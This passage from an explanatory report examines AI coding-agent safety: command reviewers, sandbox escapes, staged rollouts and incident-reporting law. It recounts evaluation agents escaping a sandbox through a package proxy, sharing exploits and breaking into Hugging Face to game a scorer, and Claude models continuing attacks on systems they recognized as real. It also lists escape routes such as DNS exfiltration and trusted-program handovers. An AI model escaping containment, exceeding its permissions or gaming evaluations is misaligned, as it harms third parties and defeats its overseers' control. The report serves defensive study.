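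The 1,100 missed commands would probably not be a random selection. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, a command attempted on 100 machines would run on about 11 of them. If 11% of the kinds of dangerous command always got through, the command would run on all 100 machines or none. Testing each command only once can't distinguish between these cases.

Many machines share the same reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviews that Claude Code requests itself usually default to Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent uses. A kind of harmful command that this model wrongly approves could therefore run on every machine that relies on it, and an attacker who found one could use it widely. Different people also make similar mistakes, but they are less likely to all approve the same command. A shared reviewer also lets Anthropic correct a known weakness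 for many users at once.

Using reviewers from several companies helps less if they all lack the same information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five reviewers that judge the text of a request or command, using 682 tasks with a hidden danger. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with these reviewers and in 19.7% without a reviewer. Auto mode had the lowest rate, although the researchers ran its reviewer on an OpenAI model instead of an Anthropic one.

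The researchers' own system, Caper, reduced the rate to 6.7%. It runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records the files it changes and the connections it attempts. A model reviews this record, and Caper keeps the result if the model approves or restores the earlier state if it doesn't. In another test, the researchers gave agents pairs of identical commands, one of which ran harmful code. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1% of the harmless ones. Without the record, the same reviewer model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

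Like Yan's prototype, Caper can't undo effects outside the sandbox, and the tests did not include attackers who adapt to it. OpenAI warns in *Auto-review* that its reviewer should complement a sandbox, not replace it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The decline in Anthropic's own study suggests such review will work best if people rarely have to answer other prompts.

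## How well have sandboxes held?

A sandbox matters most when the model and its reviewer have both failed. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for its users. Both companies have published accounts of the incident.

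### What the sandbox allowed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and separate controls governed the container's network traffic.

The containers had no direct internet access, but agents often need to install packages, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a package service hosted on its own servers. Artifactory downloaded packages from public registries and passed them on. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" and said that package installation was the only permitted use of the network.

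Like the proxies in other sandboxes, Artifactory needed internet access of its own. Many runs used the same login for it.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw forbidden internet access and an agent taking part in unauthorized communication | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the communication was |
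| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs and resumed testing on July 7 |

Two weeks before any agent ran code at Hugging Face, responders knew from the June warning that agents were using Artifactory as a route through the network. The July repairs closed the weaknesses OpenAI had found, but the agents found others and regained internet access early on July 8.

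OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The company already had software that checked many models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying the incident. The alert would also have had to lead to action, which the one in June did not.

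### What the agents reached

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly. The next day, agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face worker. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

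Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and says checks found the company's published software clean. Tampering could have spread the harm to many developers who download from the site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff first tried commercial AI models for help with a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own hardware.

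On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests linked to Artifactory inside OpenAI's own network. Later that day, agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, a week after the main activity there had ended.

Attacking Hugging Face did not help the agents on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that they had already worked out how to produce their flags by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject such flags. OpenAI's scorer did not check for flags produced by cheating.

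### Lessons for the design of sandboxes

Every service that a sandbox may contact is part of its boundary. On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine that ran its container and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory. A stronger barrier between container and host would not have closed that route.

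A sandboxed program may be able to indirectly reach anything that its permitted services can reach. A security check therefore has to cover which addresses the sandbox can contact, what each permitted service can contact, and what would happen if an agent took over that service.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives a smaller example. ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The security company Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out. OpenAI fixed the problem on February 20, 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

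OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. The company is also adding controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

Shared state can link sandboxes that look separate. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had made contact through the shared package service, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that found a weakness could tell hundreds of others about it.

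Destroying each container after its task does not prevent this, because the shared service keeps its data. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier runs had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Tighter permissions might not have been enough either. According to METR, the permissions the agents needed to install packages were enough to let them communicate. Giving each run its own package service would remove that link, but would require running many more copies of the service.

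Many persistent attempts are also more likely to find a weakness in a sandbox than one attempt is. OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A test with 100 agents would miss the weakness 99% of the time, but at least one of 20,000 agents would find it about 86% of the time. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. Because the agents shared their discoveries, one agent's success could let the others escape too.

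The agents also had a reason to keep trying. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had allowed some agents much more computing effort than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in. The company now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely, which should make them less likely to try to escape the sandbox.

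### How far the case applies to ordinary use

The incident happened in an evaluation, not in a product customers were using. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the tasks called for attacks on software. SANS says the test measured a ceiling rather than normal behavior.

Most of the damage came from an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, was also involved, with its safeguards reduced. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

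After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and system prompt cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the incident's sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

These results suggest that a customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way, but they don't show how likely it is, because OpenAI gives only the ratio and not the underlying rates. If agents had attacked infrastructure in 5% of runs before the change (an invented figure), a hundredfold cut would still leave 500 cases in a million similar runs. Ordinary coding tasks should produce far fewer, since most are solvable and do not ask for an attack. The independent investigators did not check any of this, because their agreement with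 OpenAI excluded assessing how well safeguards work.

OpenAI also reported a sandbox escape outside ExploitGym. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a day before the company disclosed its role in that breach, it said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

### Anthropic's three incidents

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until late July.

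These models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

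Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly describes how its models reached the internet, whereas OpenAI's had to exploit an unknown flaw to do so. It describes less completely what Anthropic's models did next. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real but continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The false statement in the prompt also made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

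### Three ways a sandbox can fail

Researchers have also tested sandboxes for weaknesses. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reviewed Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity, and found that agents could usually bypass the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or rely on. Public escape benchmarks show that leading models can exploit known kinds of container weakness, and Claude Mythos Preview has saturated the benchmark introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

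Marchand and colleagues deliberately put the weaknesses into their test containers, as the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the scores do not show how many real sandboxes have those weaknesses. The incident reports cannot provide a failure rate either, but they help distinguish the causes of failure, which need different fixes.

| What failed | Reported cases | Who can repair it |
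|---|---|---|
| The isolation technology | A network filter in Vercel Sandbox; the Linux kernel on an OpenAI research server | The maker, after which someone may have to install the update |
| The configuration | Anthropic's three incidents | Each operator |
| A trusted program that acts on what leaves the sandbox | Four coding agents; Artifactory at OpenAI | The program's maker, or the operator who connected it |

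A flaw in the isolation technology can expose everyone who uses it, however carefully they set it up. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial service, that could let an agent send data to addresses outside the approved list. Vercel Sandbox runs code in microVMs, which have their own kernels, but this did not help because the flaw was in the network filter.

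On July 19, agents in OpenAI's research cluster used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. Giving the container its own kernel would probably have helped.

Configuration errors are specific to each deployment, so a vendor's update won't correct them. They may also matter more than the choice of sandbox technology. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, reports that agents broke out of misconfigured containers but never out of hardened ones, whether these were standard containers or used gVisor. An operator can look for such errors by trying to reach forbidden addresses and files from inside the sandbox before an agent uses it. Anthropic lists careful checks of every path to the internet among the measures that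 could have prevented its incidents.

A trusted program can cause the failure without the agent ever exceeding its permissions. Examples include the Git scripts that some agents now protect and editor extensions that run files from the project folder. Cohen and colleagues list five of their seven findings as fixed. Google gave the other two, which concerned Antigravity, a lower priority because it judged them difficult to exploit. The three work at Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this kind of handover.

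The OpenAI incident also belongs mainly in this group, although the agents also had to exploit unknown flaws in Artifactory. Artifactory ran outside the sandbox, had more access than the agents, and acted on their requests. Moving the agents into a microVM does not solve this problem if programs outside it still act on the agents' output without checking it. Cohen and colleagues recommend running those programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and asking the user before an agent changes any file that could start one of them.

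## How is a fault stopped once it is on many machines?

Suppose a company updates its coding agent on a million machines, and the new version sometimes deletes a folder it mistakes for temporary files. The company has to notice the fault, stop the update from spreading, repair the machines that already have it, replace any credentials that may have leaked, and help customers recover their data. The later steps usually take the longest because they have to happen separately on each machine.

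### From the first report to the last machine

With so many machines, the first failure will probably come early, but a customer who finds a folder missing may blame a colleague. Someone has to connect the loss with the agent and know where to report it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends opening a channel for outside reports, deciding in advance how to rate an incident's severity, and holding drills. These practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies note that they may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

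Withdrawing the update protects only the machines that have not yet installed it. To stop the agent on the others, the company must have built a shutdown mechanism beforehand. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example if it is halfway through moving a database. Saul (2026), in *Incident response preparation AI systems*, advises companies to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking their live systems, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Saul manages the team at Amazon's cloud division that helps customers with security incidents.

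A hasty shutdown can destroy evidence that investigators need. Discarding a container removes a hostile program but also any logs stored inside it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with allied agencies, recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

Repair then depends on how quickly customers install the corrected version. If half of the remaining machines install it each week, 62,500 of the original million still have the fault after four weeks and about 1,000 after ten. If 5% of customers never update, 50,000 machines keep the fault indefinitely. A new version may also fail to remove what the old one installed, as happened with the altered Cursor extension.

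Replacing credentials can be a large task too. If 10,000 affected machines each hold five credentials, someone has to replace 50,000. Saul recommends listing in advance every key and service account that an agent uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, which leaves fewer to replace. The owner should also test that the old credentials no longer work, as Cline now does.

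The company can restore customers' files itself only if it holds copies. Otherwise, customers have to restore them from their own backups. If each customer needs half an hour of help, 10,000 customers need 5,000 hours and a million need 500,000. The backup must also predate the deletion. If a customer keeps each backup for two weeks and notices the missing folder after three weeks, none of the remaining backups contain it.

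The three US agencies advise operators to verify that the containment works and strengthen it before restarting the agents. When OpenAI resumed its ExploitGym tests in July 2026, the agents regained internet access the next day.

### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company offers a new version to a small share of machines, waits, and continues only if it sees no problem. If it notices a fault when the update is on 10,000 of a million machines, it stops the release, and the other 990,000 never receive the fault.

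Whether the company notices the fault depends on how common it is. The table applies to a fault that acts soon after installation and affects each machine independently.

| Machines on which the fault does damage | Expected number harmed at the 1% stage | Chance of at least one failure at that stage | Expected number harmed if the release continues to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
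| 1 in 100 | 100 | Nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |

Staging works best against the faults that would harm the most machines. The rare faults it misses harm few machines, but the losses can still be large if one of those machines belongs to an administrator with access to all of a company's data.

Even several failures may not stand out. Suppose a company with 10,000 deployed machines normally receives about 20 complaints a day about lost files, and the fault adds five. The daily total often varies by that much anyway. With 100,000 machines, the company would expect 200 complaints and receive 250, which is well outside the usual variation, but by then the fault has reached ten times as many customers.

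Staging can fail to contain a delayed fault. If a fault acts 30 days after installation and the company waits one day between stages, the update will be on every machine weeks before the first failure. Longer waits would help, but few companies can wait a month at every stage. An attacker who has altered an update can take advantage of this by keeping the hostile code inactive until the release is complete.

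### The CrowdStrike outage

An outage in July 2024, which did not involve a language model, shows what can happen without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, and on July 19 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate.

The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of this type of rule, which listed 21 pieces of information for the software to examine, and the software, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble because all earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never had to look at it.

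One of the new rules required a particular value for the 21st item in a list. The list had no 21st item, so the software read memory beyond the end of the list. Because this part of the software runs in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole machine.

Several checks had missed the problem. All 12 cases in CrowdStrike's automated tests accepted any value in the 21st position. The program that checked new rules before release assumed that the software would supply 21 pieces. Earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines, but that did not show that a rule using the 21st piece would work.

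CrowdStrike had treated such rules as configuration data rather than program code, and released them without staging. In its review, the company concluded that every new set should go out in stages. New rules now go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose where and when to install them. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the additional stages were in place by August 6.

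Staging the update would probably have limited this outage, because the fault acted soon after installation and a crashed computer is easy to notice. If CrowdStrike had stopped the update after it reached 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but a machine that crashes every time it starts may be unable to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. By July 29, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before, and that number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Linux and macOS computers were unaffected because they do not use the file (CrowdStrike, *Technical Details*), so companies with a mix of operating systems kept some of their machines running.

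Agent companies can make the same mistake with anything that changes an agent's behavior without changing its program. A new system prompt, default setting or hosted model can cause failures on every machine, and each needs its own staged release.

### Hosted models, agent programs and downloaded weights

How quickly a company can undo a bad release depends on who controls the faulty part.

| Faulty part | Who can stop it | What can remain |
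|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, for all customers at once | Code the model has already written, and damage already done |
| Agent program | The vendor can publish a correction, and each user or administrator must install it | Old versions on machines that do not update |
| Downloaded model weights | Each person or company that holds a copy | Every copy that its holder does not delete or replace |

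A provider that finds a dangerous tendency in a hosted model can switch back to the previous version, and each agent's next request will go to that version. The provider can also introduce a new model in stages, sending it only 1% of requests at first. But the same control lets a careless provider move every customer to a worse model on the same day.

An agent program is slower to correct because copies of it are on users' machines. If the program depends on the vendor's hosted model, the vendor can also refuse requests from faulty versions until users update. This would stop the agent quickly, but it would also interrupt the work of everyone still using those versions. It would not stop hostile code that the program had already installed and that runs without the model.

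Nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. The publisher can withdraw the original file, issue a corrected one and warn users, but it usually does not know who has copies, and some people will have passed them on or built modified models from them. A vendor whose agent program runs such models could update the program to block the faulty version, but this would protect only people who install the update and leave the block in place.

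An advantage of downloaded weights is that they change only if their holder changes them. A company that has tested a copy can therefore keep using it without any risk that the publisher will introduce a new fault.

### Automatic updates or fixed versions

Automatic updates deliver faults as quickly as corrections. An organization can instead stay on one version and change it only after running its own tests. Podala Narasimha, for example, identifies each container image by a cryptographic hash of its contents, so a machine cannot start a different image under the same name.

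Keeping a program at one version blocks faulty and hostile releases, but it also leaves in place every flaw discovered since, such as the one the Slammer worm used. For an agent program, it also does little to stabilize behavior if the provider can change the hosted model behind it.

Waiting a day before installing new versions would probably have avoided two of the attacks described earlier, since Cline's altered package and the altered Cursor extension were each available for less than a day. But the delay works partly because other customers install first and report problems. If everyone waited a day, some faults would appear a day later.

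The delay also creates a risk when the new version corrects a flaw that attackers already know about. Suppose that one release in 500 is harmful and the vendor withdraws any harmful release within a day, while an attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of exploiting a known flaw on a machine during that day (both figures are invented). Waiting makes sense for an ordinary release. For the security correction, waiting avoids a 1 in 500 risk but exposes the machine to one ten times as large, so if the two kinds of harm are similar, the organization should install the correction at once.

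That policy requires vendors to mark urgent corrections clearly, which Anthropic did not do for the plugin flaw. An attacker can also label a hostile release as urgent.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both keeping outside components up to date and restricting agents to approved versions of their tools. An organization can do both only if it tests and approves new versions quickly. A small business without staff to do this is probably safer with automatic updates from a vendor that releases them in stages.

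### Central settings and government guidance

In a company with 10,000 agent users, some will turn off a sandbox or approve a risky tool. Central settings let administrators make these choices for everyone. In Claude Code, for example, an administrator can prevent commands from running without the sandbox when it fails to start.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further, recommending that each agent have its own identity in a central register and that systems refuse access to any agent not listed. A central service should check each request against the organization's rules when the agent makes it. If administrators learn that a tool is faulty, they can block it there once, and every agent that depends on the service loses access to the tool at its next request. The agents must not be able to change their own permissions or decide which actions need human approval.

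Podala Narasimha's design enforces similar rules on the Kubernetes servers that the agents manage. It stops agents from deleting running programs and makes them propose the change for review instead. These proposals also leave a history that staff can use to undo mistakes. The design limits how often an agent may act, so an agent can't repeat a harmful action indefinitely. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works.

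Administrators need to keep these settings where agents cannot change them. An unconfined agent could edit a settings file in its user's home folder, but not one that requires administrator rights. Central settings can also cause many machines to fail together. A rule that mistakenly blocks a company's own database would stop all 10,000 agents at once, so administrators should try new rules on a few machines first.

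Government guidance also applies staging to agents' permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, give agents more access and independence gradually, and reduce both after failures. It also recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organization can return to one known to behave well, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's AI policy, adds that government agencies should promptly shut down agents they no longer need, because forgotten agents may keep their access.

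Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Much of this advice adapts established security practice, which makes it plausible, but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents when organizations apply it to agents.

### Which incidents companies must report

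Two US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by Senate bill *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
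| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds an agent on another company's model does not have to report under either law, unless it has also trained such a model itself. The two laws define a reportable incident in the same way, as any of the following:

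- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

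Many small losses could qualify only as a catastrophic risk that has become real. For property damage, both laws set the threshold for such a risk at more than $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Lost files could count, because the definition of property includes intangible property. But if each customer lost $1,000, more than a million customers would have to be affected. The overpriced database in the earlier example cost 1,000 users $1.8 million in total, which is far below the threshold.

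The definitions leave unclear what counts as a "single" incident. One faulty update that damages a million machines could plausibly count. A million separate mistakes by the same model over a year would be harder to treat as one incident, even if they had a common cause.

The model must also have helped someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An agent that deletes the wrong folder while trying to follow instructions does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Most of the accidental data losses described in earlier sections would therefore not be reportable, however many customers they affected.

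OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious than a lost folder, but it caused no known deaths or injuries and no known loss near $1 billion. It could probably qualify only under the rule on deception, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether OpenAI designed the test to provoke deception.

The voluntary US practices set a much lower threshold. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The practices set no minimum loss and also cover near misses. The Replit deletion would probably count, because the agent ignored a code freeze. A prompt injection attack would not count on its own, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction.

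The practices recommend notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties, but no one can enforce them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

Members of the public can also report incidents to both state offices, but the same definitions apply. Reports to these offices are exempt from public-records requests in both states. From 2028, the New York office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.
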